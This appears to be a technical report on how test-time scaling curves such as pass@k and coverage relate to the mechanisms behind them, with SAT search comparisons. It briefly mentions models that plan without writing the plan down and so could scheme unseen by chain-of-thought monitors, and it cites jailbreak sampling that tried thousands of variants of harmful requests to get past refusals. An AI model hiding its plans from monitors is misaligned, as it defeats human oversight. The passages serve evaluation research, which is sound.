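# What aggregate capability curves can and cannot reveal about how a model reasons

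## The curves, and the mechanisms proposed to explain them

A large language model can use more or less compute to answer a question. It can write a longer stretch of reasoning before answering, or it can make many attempts from which a program selects one. Developers call this test-time scaling, and they usually plot the average score on a set of problems against the compute used. If the score rises steadily, by about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, a reader might conclude that the model is searching: exploring different approaches, dropping the bad ones and building on the good ones.

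This inference is common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, credits the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI to "scaling inference-time search", and many people drew similar conclusions from the plot OpenAI published for the earlier o1. Yet a model that made many unconnected guesses, with a reliable checker to pick out a right one, would also score higher as its budget grew. Its mechanism, meaning the process that produces its answers, would differ from the search credited to o3. The curve records how often the answers are right, and its shape does not obviously distinguish one mechanism from the other.

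### What the curves plot

An aggregate curve is a score averaged over many problems and plotted against one variable. On a score-versus-compute curve, the variable is the compute spent per problem when answering. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define it as

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\left[U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\right]$$

Here *x* is a problem, *B* the budget, *ô* the output the whole system returns within that budget, and *U* the score for that output, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The symbol ξ stands for the system's randomness, which makes the same model give different answers on different runs. The expectation averages over both problems and runs.

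McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, build a slightly different curve at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. For each run, they record the token count at which the model first reaches its best score. They count the run as zero before that point and as its best score from then on, then average over runs to get the curve. Unlike *G(B)*, this curve can never fall, even if the model later abandons a right answer. Evaluators usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps to the right multiply the budget by the same factor, so a straight line means that equal gains require exponentially more compute.

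An average score hides which problems a model solves and how reliably it solves them. A score of 50% could come from a model that always solves half the problems and never the other half, or from one that solves every problem on half of its runs. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a newer model's higher curve may come from solving new tasks, solving the old ones more reliably, or solving them with fewer tokens, and that the aggregate does not show which. For questions about mechanism, the most damaging loss is the order of events inside a run, including which ideas came up, which ones the model dropped, and whether a later attempt used an earlier one.

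A score-versus-difficulty curve plots a model's score against a measure of how hard the task is. Some measures, such as the size of a puzzle or the time a skilled person needs, are independent of the model. Others are calculated from models' own output. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, drew 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five bins by the model's own success rate. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) measures difficulty by averaging accuracy over several models or by counting the tokens they write. Such bins are useful for choosing a method to suit each level of difficulty, which is what Snell and colleagues wanted them for. But a model's single-attempt score has to fall across bins built from that same score, so the fall is not evidence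 about how the model works.

### The unit on the compute axis

Changing the unit on a curve's horizontal axis can change the curve's shape, so anyone who reasons from the shape needs to know what the axis measures.

Attempts are the simplest and crudest unit. Hariri and colleagues note that equal numbers of attempts can require different amounts of compute, because scoring the candidates also takes compute, and a selection rule that compares every pair among *n* candidates needs on the order of *n*² comparisons.

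The number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) is a closer measure of the computation used. Within one model, *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats computation as proportional to the tokens written, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. Converting tokens into operations would then only shift a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. But the proportionality is approximate. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) observes that a model making one long attempt must attend to an ever longer context, so the same number of tokens takes more computation than in several short attempts. The conversion would therefore change the curve's shape as well as its position. Token counts are even less reliable for comparing systems. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) warns that counts from different harnesses (the programs that run a model as an agent) are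 not fully comparable.

Money is an easy measure to understand. But *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) acknowledges that its cost figures reflect prices on the day of data collection, and a price cut moves every point on a curve plotted against cost even when the model hasn't changed.

Which method scales better can depend on whether compute is measured in tokens or elapsed time, so any such comparison should name the unit. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared serial compute, spent on extending one attempt, with parallel compute, spent on running several separate attempts. On competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model reached a similar accuracy with nine times fewer tokens when it worked serially. The parallel version reached it 1.6 times sooner, because the hardware can process many attempts at once with little extra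 delay. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked the efficiency of 14 models on school arithmetic problems by tokens and by elapsed seconds, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.27.

### Four ways through one maze

The four proposed mechanisms differ in what information passes from one step to the next. A small maze is enough to distinguish them. It has six forks with two paths at each, so there are 64 possible routes. Only one route leads to a key after the third fork and then to the locked exit after the sixth.

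Repeated sampling is like searching a maze by walking a complete route at random, trying the door at the end, and starting again from the entrance if it doesn't open. The walker remembers nothing from earlier attempts and learns which route is right only when the door opens.

*Search.* The walker finds that turning left at the first fork leads to a wall, goes back, and never turns left there again. The walker is now using what they learned from an unfinished route to choose the next step. Ruling out the wrong first turn eliminates 32 of the 64 possible routes, whereas ruling out one complete route eliminates only one. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) builds a theory of reasoning models on this difference between rejecting a whole attempt and rejecting its opening steps, or prefix.

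*Planning.* Before moving, the walker reasons that the exit is locked, so the key must come first, and that the key is somewhere on the right. The walker therefore turns right, having chosen this step by working backwards from a later one already in mind. A good planner may never retrace a step, so planning does not require search.

*Decomposition.* Two people split the job, one looking for the route from the entrance to the key and the other for the route from the key's hook to the exit. Each half has eight possible routes and its own check, and only a finished result passes between the halves.

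The four can be combined. Each of the two people could solve their half by walking at random, and deciding to divide the maze at the key takes some planning. Published usage is also looser than these definitions. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists repeated sampling under "search strategies", next to tree search. In *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), "sequential scaling" means breaking a problem into steps or sub-questions, while in *VerilogMonkey* (2025) it means producing outputs one after another, each drawing on the last. Some disagreements about whether a model "searches" probably come from different definitions of the word.

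### Counting successes

The random walker has a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding on any one attempt, and this rate is called pass@1. For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this coverage.

Coverage measures the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Picking out the correct attempt takes a verifier, meaning anything that judges whether a candidate answer or partial solution is right. In the maze, the door is a perfect verifier. For real tasks, verifiers range from proof checkers and software tests to the model's own assessment of its work. Brown and colleagues note that in coding and formal proof, where automatic checks exist, higher coverage translates directly into better performance. Without such a check, a correct answer can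 be among the candidates and never reach the user.

Search requires more of a verifier because it must judge partial solutions. Hariri and colleagues call a partial check sound if it rejects a prefix only when no continuation could be correct. Rejecting a path because a wall blocks the corridor is sound, but rejecting a half-finished proof because a trained model scores it poorly generally is not. If a program discards every prefix that leads to a right answer, more compute within that search cannot recover the answer.

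The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time or compute, given that it has not happened yet. If the event is success, the random walker's hazard rate stays at 1 in 64 because the walker learns nothing from failed attempts. Even just crossing off failed routes would raise the rate to 1 in 63 on the second attempt and 1 in 62 on the third. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, use a constant hazard rate as their baseline for mathematical proofs, so each further block of 200,000 tokens has the same chance of producing a proof if none has been found so far.

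That describes one problem, but a benchmark contains many, and the model is more likely to solve some than others, just as a maze with two forks is easier than one with twenty. This variation is called heterogeneity. An aggregate curve combines the hazard rates of all the problems into one line, which causes much of the difficulty in inferring mechanisms from curves.

### Where a mechanism can sit

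The claim that a model searches may refer to the program around the model, the text the model writes, or the computation behind each token of that text. It can be true of one of these and false of the others.

Snell and colleagues compare three procedures in which a program runs a language model alongside a second model trained to score individual reasoning steps. In best-of-N, which is repeated sampling, the language model writes *N* full solutions and the scorer picks one. In beam search, the program collects several candidates for the next step and continues only from the few that score best. Lookahead search also runs each candidate a few steps further before scoring it. In all three, the language model's job is to continue whatever text the program gives it. Any search is done by the program, and anyone with the source code can confirm this by reading it.

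The second place is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, where no outside program manages the alternatives. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes models trained on written records of A\*, a classic path-finding algorithm, solving small mazes, so that they learn to write out the whole search as one stream of text. Wolf and colleagues study the less tidy version found in current reasoning models, which make an attempt, criticise it and try again with the failed attempt still in view. In their account, the criticism has to identify a faulty step and make that step less likely next time. Without that effect, a text full of "wait, let me try another way" could be repeated sampling written down in a single document, and it would look much the same as a text in which the criticism worked.

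The third place is the network's internal activity, which need not appear in words. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys this kind of reasoning, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a model makes its decision within the first few tokens, before it has written the argument that supposedly leads there. Planning is defined most exactly at this level. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require that an internal representation of a future word cause the model both to produce that word later and to produce a context that fits it. Their example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model that plans already represents *accountant* at "is", so it writes "an" rather than "a".

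The second condition rules out cases such as a model reciting 0, 2, 4, 6, where an observer could read the upcoming numbers from the model's internal state but no one would call it planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that the representation of a later word influence the words before it. To establish that influence, researchers have to change the representation and observe what happens to the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) raises the possibility that behavioural evaluations, which include benchmark scores, cannot detect such representations at all.

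### Why the mechanism matters

One reason is forecasting. A developer who has measured a model at one compute budget wants to know how much better it would do with ten times more. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) observes that with independent attempts, once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more compute. A process that learns from its failures may have better prospects. Hasan and colleagues point out that two solvers with identical success rates on short runs may respond differently to longer ones. One may lack the key idea, while the other finds it but runs out of room to complete the proof.

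The other reason is safety. Governments and companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and have to decide what a score implies outside the test. McFadyen and colleagues relate the high-compute end of the curve to what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end to misuse by people with less. The mechanism determines what else those people would need. If a score came from a thousand attempts and a perfect checker, an attacker needs the checker too. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but there is usually no such check for open-ended expert reasoning. If the model instead finds and repairs its own mistakes within a single chain of thought, ordinary access to the model is enough.

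Whether a model writes its plan in the chain of thought also matters for oversight. A monitor that reads the chain of thought has some chance of noticing a written plan. Hanna and Ameisen say one reason to study unwritten planning is that it could let a model scheme (pursue concealed aims) without alerting the monitor.

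## How independent sampling produces smooth curves

### From one problem to a benchmark

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass}@k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For the random walker in the maze, with *p* = 1/64, the chance of at least one success is 15% after 10 attempts, 64% after 64 and 99% after 300. Each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, so that chance shrinks exponentially. With attempts on a logarithmic axis, the curve is an S that starts flat, steepens, and flattens again near 100%. Reaching 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts as reaching 10%, whatever *p* is, so a harder problem has almost the same S further to the right.

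No single problem, then, can produce a line that climbs steadily while the budget grows ten-thousandfold. A benchmark can, because its curve is an average over problems with different values of *p*. If *f*(*p*) is the density of those values, meaning how thickly the problems cluster around each success rate, coverage is

$$\text{pass}_{\mathcal D}@k = 1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

Suppose the success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1. A quarter of the problems then have success rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, another quarter between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on. For budgets well below 10,000 attempts, the integral works out to roughly

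$$\text{pass}_{\mathcal D}@k \approx \frac{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1k}{\ln 10{,}000}$$

The sum on top grows like the logarithm of *k*, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds as much as 25 percentage points. The table compares this benchmark with one that has the same single-attempt score but equally difficult problems.

| Attempts | Coverage, every problem at *p* = 0.109 | Coverage, success rates spread from 0.0001 to 1 | Spread case: chance that the next attempt solves a problem still unsolved |
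|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 1.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 56% | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 80% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.02% |

The third column is nearly a straight line up to 1,000 attempts, although no attempt uses anything from an earlier one. It is straight because the S-curves are staggered. The first few attempts solve most of the easiest quarter, and each further tenfold increase brings the next quarter within reach.

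The last column is the hazard rate of success for the benchmark as a whole. It starts at 11% on the first attempt and falls by a factor of more than 200 by the thousandth. The hazard rate on each individual problem never changes, so the fall is not a sign that the model is running out of ideas or repeating itself. The aggregate falls because the easy problems tend to be solved first, which leaves a harder mix. After *k* failed rounds, the density of success rates among the remaining problems is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*), which shifts towards zero as *k* grows. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this shift in a method that stops working on a problem once it is solved and gives the remaining attempts to the others, so the mix of difficulties changes every round. For a broad class of starting mixes, the remaining success rates approach a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family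 of distributions between 0 and 1.

Psychologists found the same averaging effect in human learning data. Mixing constant hazard rates can make the aggregate rate fall but never rise, which is one of the few limits on what such a mixture can reproduce.

### When the average is a power law

Brown and colleagues had found such curves in real models before anyone explained them. They drew up to 10,000 independent solutions per problem and saw coverage grow almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, in some cases across the whole range. The small model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contests. For most tasks and models, a power law fitted the logarithm of coverage *c* well:

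$$-\log c \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

The fit was noticeably worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted horizontally, so a stronger model needed fewer attempts to reach the same success rate, by a roughly constant factor.

This power law is odd given the formula for one problem. When coverage is close to 1, −log *c* is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. For a single problem that quantity falls exponentially, and an exponential eventually falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle with two theorems. Together they state that

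$$f(p)\sim C\,p^{\,b-1}\ \ (p\to 0)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad -\log(\text{pass}_{\mathcal D}@k)\sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}\ \ (k\to\infty)$$

Here *C* and *b* are positive constants, and so is Γ(*b*), the gamma function evaluated at *b*. The aggregate follows a power law for large budgets if and only if the density of success rates behaves like a power of *p* near zero. The first theorem proves the implication from left to right, and the second proves the converse under some mild regularity conditions.

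A rough calculation shows why the two exponents are tied together. After *k* attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose success rate is well above 1/*k* and has solved few of those well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with *p* < 1/*k*, which is

$$\int_0^{1/k} C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp=\frac{C}{b}\,k^{-b}$$

This approximation gets the exponent right but the constant wrong, because the real cut-off at 1/*k* is gradual. So *b* measures how many nearly impossible problems the benchmark contains for this model. If the density is flat near zero, *b* is 1, and ten times as many attempts cut the number of unsolved problems to a tenth. If problems are concentrated near zero, *b* is smaller and the number falls more slowly. Halving −log *c* takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many attempts. On the MATH problems, Schaeffer and colleagues report exponents from 0.194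 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest, so each halving takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

They tested the explanation on Brown and colleagues' records of the Pythia models attempting those 128 problems. On each problem, −log pass@*k* fell exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law. The way researchers estimate pass@*k* nearly guarantees the exponential fall on each problem. They count the correct answers among all *N* attempts and calculate how often *k* attempts picked at random from the *N* would include a correct one. This calculation uses the number of correct answers but not their order, so the estimated curve would have been exactly the same if every success had come in a burst at the end, as might happen with a system that learned from its failures.

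The second half matters more. The success rates on the 128 problems did cluster near zero, with a density that roughly followed a power of *p*. The exponent calculated from a distribution fitted to these rates agreed closely with the exponent fitted directly to the curve. Because both estimates use the same counts, their agreement shows that the fitted distribution describes the data well, but it is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would have been.

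A case where the power law failed is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed data from Hughes and colleagues, who had tried up to 10,000 variants of each harmful request to see whether any would get past a model's refusals. For most of the models, the aggregate followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B, the unsolved share fell faster than any power law because of how success rates were distributed. All 159 requests succeeded within the budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

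Strictly speaking, the log-uniform benchmark in the table is another exception. Schaeffer and colleagues find that if its smallest success rate is *a*, the unsolved share eventually shrinks like (1 − *a*)^*k*/*k*, which is close to exponential. With *a* = 0.0001, this begins at around 10,000 attempts. Because a real benchmark has finitely many problems, it has a smallest non-zero success rate, and its curve must also become close to exponential if the budget grows large enough. The theorems describe an idealised, infinite supply of problems. A power law can therefore describe only part of a real benchmark's curve, and over a few orders of magnitude it may be hard to distinguish from a straight line against log *k*.

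### Other explanations that fit the same curves

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reached the power law by a different route, assuming from the start that each problem's failure probability comes from a Beta distribution. Averaging then gives, for large *k*,

$$\text{pass}@k \approx A\left(1-c\,k^{-\beta}\right)$$

where *A* is the highest coverage the model can ever reach, *c* is a constant, and β plays the part of *b* above. (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) derives a power law from the same assumption.) Fitted to several of Brown and colleagues' curves for mathematics and coding, β came out at around 0.35.

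Levi then fitted the same curves with a second model that has no variation in difficulty at all. Every problem has the same failure probability *q*, but successive attempts resemble each other, so that the *i*-th attempt is worth only *i*^(−κ) of an independent one, for some constant κ. After *k* attempts the model has in effect made

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} i^{-\kappa}$$

independent attempts, and coverage is *A*(1 − *q*^(*k*_eff)). For large *k* this fits about as well as the Beta model.

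One model assumes that problems differ and attempts are independent, while the other assumes that problems are alike and the language model increasingly repeats itself. The second is known to be wrong for these data, because Brown and colleagues drew every attempt independently, and Levi offers it only as an effective description. Even so, this false account of how the answers arose fits the curve, and only knowledge of the sampling procedure rules it out.

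Levi also produced coverage curves of the predicted form with a variational autoencoder, a small network that does no search or planning. It compresses images and reconstructs them with some randomness. A trial counted as a success if the network reproduced a clothing picture from its training data closely enough.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, directly measured whether attempts at the same problem depend on each other. They used public data from a small Llama model that attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, and the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. Two attempts at a randomly chosen problem do tend to succeed or fail together, but almost entirely because some problems are easier than others.

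This second kind of correlation limits how precisely anyone can know the height of a curve. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem, then *n* attempts per problem are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating the benchmark's average score. As *n* grows this approaches 1/ρ, which Bay and Yearick call the correlation ceiling. In Brown and colleagues' data ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so the ceiling is about two. Attempting 128 school arithmetic problems 10,000 times each pins down the average single-attempt score about as well as attempting some 270 fresh problems once. To estimate that average, an evaluator should add problems, since further attempts at the old ones contribute very little.

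Extending a coverage curve beyond the measured budget is harder still. Suppose a model scores 50% with one attempt at each problem. If every problem has a success probability of *p* = 0.5, coverage at ten attempts will be 99.9%, but if the model always solves half the problems and never the other half, coverage will stay at 50%. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish these cases, but adding more problems would not. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) generalises this result to *n* attempts per problem. Even an unlimited number of problems then determines only the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*^*n*. Coverage beyond *n* attempts also depends on higher powers, so the data are consistent with a range of curves.

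Forecasters narrow that range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. In simulations where they knew the true exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues recovered it by fitting such a distribution, using roughly 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts than they needed when fitting a line to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to distrust the fitted line, whose points all come from the same attempts and so are not the independent observations that ordinary regression assumes. But the attempts did not measure how many problems have success rates too small to show up, so the distribution-based forecast depends on the assumed shape for that number. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* therefore recommends reading each forecast alongside the full range of curves that the counts allow. This seems right, particularly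 for safety tests, where the rare successes may matter most.

### Choosing one answer

Without a perfect verifier, coverage can rise much more than the score of the answer that a user receives. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at each of their MATH problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. To select one answer, they tried taking the most common, taking the one that a separately trained scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. The largest improvement from any of these was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

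Bay and Yearick explain exactly how the score changes when the most common answer is selected. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. Ten attempts will include the right answer at least once in 97% of cases. But as the number of attempts grows, the observed frequencies settle towards 30% and 40%, so the wrong answer wins the vote more reliably, and the score on this problem falls from 30% with one attempt towards zero. The average score over a benchmark approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling, and it does not depend on the number of attempts. With a limited number of attempts, the aggregate curve combines problems where voting helps with problems where it hurts, so it can rise, level off or turn down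 without any change in how the model generates answers.

In the record of 500 mathematics problems, coverage reached 88% at 256 attempts, while voting levelled off at 45% by about the 64th. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting solved more than that because wrong answers often scatter, so a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes. On school arithmetic with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage reached 100% and voting levelled off at 87%. These plateaus come from how each problem's answers are distributed, not from correlation between attempts, since attempts at one problem were practically independent.

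Programmers can usually do better than a vote by running tests on each candidate program and keeping the first that passes. But tests are incomplete, so a wrong program can pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and ran much more thorough tests on them. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced such false positives more often.

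False positives limit the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach, because more attempts do not make the tests stricter. If a strong model is right on 90% of its first attempts, and only 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are right, the weak model cannot catch up however many attempts it makes. Brown and colleagues found that weaker models with many attempts overtook a stronger model's single attempt, but that result therefore depends on how good the checks were.

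Stroebl and colleagues also found that the false-positive rate rises with the number of attempts. They note that this is surprising at first, since each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. They attribute it to the same change in the pool that lowers the aggregate hazard rate, and illustrate this with a simplified model. Using values based on Llama 3.1 8B, they treat 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

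About 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. If the tests reject the first program, there is an 83% chance that the task is hard. The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third. With an unlimited budget, some program eventually passes for every task, but only about 72% of those programs are correct, compared with 56% of first attempts. Coverage in the same model would approach 100%.

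Whether the curve then levels off or falls depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong program counts the same as no program, extra attempts do no harm and the curve flattens. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt in this model already does more harm than good. In the researchers' experiments on HumanEval, with the penalty for a mistake set at four times the value of a success, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models whose curves they compared. The researchers could not explain why the false-positive rate climbed steeply for some models and slowly for others.

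A model can also verify its own answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question, then asked it many times whether each answer was correct. They kept the answer it judged correct most often, using direct comparisons to settle near-ties. On 15 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model solved one problem with a single attempt, four by voting among 200 answers, and eight with self-verification. Voting among 1,000 answers solved only three. These are single runs on a small set, but the pattern was similar on 140 logic questions, where the model got 63 correct with one attempt, 75 with voting and 97 with self-verification.

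Majority voting returns the most common answer, but checking can select a correct answer that appears only once. On one AIME problem, 124 of the model's 200 answers were 1, which is wrong, and only one was 601, which is correct. When the model checked its solutions, it gave the correct one an average score of 0.98 and the common wrong answer 0.36, so checking favored 601 where voting would have chosen 1.

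Zhao and colleagues call their method "sampling-based search", but this report counts it as repeated sampling because no answer draws on an earlier one. It still scored slightly higher on the AIME problems than the published result for o1-preview, which they describe as trained to search internally. Two systems can thus reach similar scores even when one only samples and checks answers.

Zhao and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy rose as the pool of candidates grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers to reject. They looked only at questions where at least one candidate was right, left out those that voting already solved, and kept the number of checks per candidate fixed. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a carefully argued correct solution, which is easier to recognise than a correct answer with gaps in its reasoning. If so, the score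 of the selected answer can rise both because there are more correct answers and because there are easier ones to verify, even though the model generates each answer exactly as it did before.

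## What search and decomposition do to a curve

The curves in the previous section came from attempts that share no information. To see what changes when later steps use information from earlier ones, it is safest to start with hand-written programs, whose mechanisms are already known. Computer scientists describe such programs by their run-time distribution, which is the probability that a given algorithm has solved a given problem by each amount of compute. For repeated sampling, this is the familiar 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

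### A search that looks like guessing

WalkSAT is an algorithm for satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution is a set of values that meets every condition. WalkSAT starts with random values. It then repeatedly picks a violated condition at random and flips one of that condition's variables, which repairs it. If some flip would break no other condition, WalkSAT makes that flip. Otherwise it flips either a random variable from the condition or the one that breaks the fewest others, and a parameter called noise sets how often it chooses at random. Although WalkSAT works with complete sets of values rather than partial ones, it counts as search here because the faults in the current set determine what it tries next.

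Hoos and Stützle (1999), in *Towards a Characterisation of the Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms*, ran WalkSAT 1,000 times on each of many random puzzles, chosen from the range where such puzzles are hardest. On the hardest one with 100 variables, half the runs finished within 61,082 flips. The chance that a run was still going after *t* flips closely followed

$$P(T>t)=2^{-t/m}$$

where *T* is the number of flips a run needs and *m* is the median. This is an exponential, the same form that independent guessing gives. A run that had already failed for 200,000 flips had about a 1.1% chance of succeeding in the next 1,000, and so did a run that had failed for 20,000.

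The fit was good only for hard puzzles. The exponential passed a standard statistical test for 7% of the puzzles with 50 variables, 10% of those with 100 and 26% of those with 200, but for almost all of the puzzles that took longest. Hoos and Stützle attribute the misfit to the start of each run. WalkSAT starts from random values that violate many conditions, and it has practically no chance of finding a solution while it repairs these violations. This phase takes up much of the run on an easy puzzle.

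WalkSAT is clearly not guessing blindly, since 100 variables allow about 10^30 combinations of values. It can look memoryless because it carries forward only the current candidate. After the first repairs, a run moves among candidates that violate few conditions. Its position soon has little to do with how long it has been running, so the chance of reaching a solution in the next thousand flips stays about the same. A walker in the maze who backs out of every dead end but never marks the walls would behave similarly. Hoos and Stützle suggest that such algorithms may in effect be doing "random sampling from a much smaller space", though they leave open what that space would be. On a hard puzzle, the search therefore moves the curve far to the left but hardly changes its shape.

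Restarting WalkSAT from new random values therefore neither helps nor hurts, apart from the time spent repeating the first repairs. If the noise is too low, however, runs get trapped, their hazard rate of success falls, and restarts help.

Averaging over puzzles can give the wrong answer about restarting a search. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013, first presented in 1998), Hoos and Stützle averaged WalkSAT's run-time distributions over 100 puzzles. The averaged curve implied that restarting after about 750 flips would be best, but no individual puzzle had a best restart time. The apparent optimum came from mixing easy puzzles with hard ones.

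Not every local search is memoryless. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) cites several studies in which run times on random puzzles followed a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail than an exponential. In *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, Wörz and Lorenz (2021) added conditions to a puzzle in 5,000 different ways without changing its solutions. The average number of flips needed followed a lognormal distribution across these versions. They also proved that restarts shorten the expected run time of any algorithm whose run times are long-tailed by their definition.

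Adding memory to an algorithm that had none gives the clearest contrast. GRASP is an optimisation method that repeatedly builds a partly random solution and improves it by small changes. The time it takes to reach a target quality usually follows an exponential distribution. In *Exploiting run time distributions to compare sequential and parallel stochastic local search*, Ribeiro, Rosseti and Vallejos examined versions that reuse earlier results, either by exploring the solutions between a new one and a good old one or by looking for patterns that good solutions share. In their examples, the run times of these versions no longer followed an exponential distribution. Reusing earlier results can therefore change the shape of a run-time distribution, but the researchers needed hundreds of runs on a single problem to see the change.

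### A search that gets stuck

Backtracking search produces a very different curve. The program assigns values to the variables one at a time, and when those values contradict each other, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. It tracks what it has tried, so it never searches the same region twice and must eventually finish. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) made such programs break ties at random and ran them up to 10,000 times on the same problem. When the task was to complete a partly filled square so that every symbol appears once in each row and column, half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were unfinished after a million.

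Gomes and colleagues describe these as heavy tails, in which the chance of needing more than *x* backtracks falls only as a power of *x*:

$$P(X>x)\sim C\,x^{-\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<2$$

Their estimates of α ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. The hazard rate of success in such a tail is about α/*x*, so a run that has lasted twice as long is half as likely to finish at the next backtrack. They attribute this to a few critical variables that largely determine the rest. The program finishes almost at once if it sets those well at the start, but after a bad early choice it can spend an exponentially long time rearranging variables that don't matter.

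Schaeffer and colleagues derived the same kind of power law for coverage by averaging over problems of unequal difficulty. Here it arises on a single problem, because some runs begin well and others badly. A power law in the unsolved share could therefore come from independent sampling on a varied benchmark or from backtracking search on one problem. Gomes and colleagues also ran WalkSAT on one of the logistics problems and found no heavy tail, so the curve's shape can depend on the search algorithm even when the problem is fixed.

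Restarts remove the tail. On a larger square, about 70% of runs had failed after 300 backtracks. When the program started afresh every four backtracks, the failure rate for the same total fell to around 0.01%. The cutoff, or the number of backtracks allowed before a restart, has to suit the problem. On a planning problem about moving packages between cities, finding a solution took an average of 1,861 backtracks with a cutoff of 16. The average was 147,816 with a cutoff of 4, because runs that short rarely succeed, and 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000.

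The proof that this always works is short. If a run exceeds its cutoff *c* with probability *P*(*X* > *c*), and each restart is independent, then the chance of needing more than *s* backtracks in total is at most

$$P(X>c)^{\lfloor s/c\rfloor}$$

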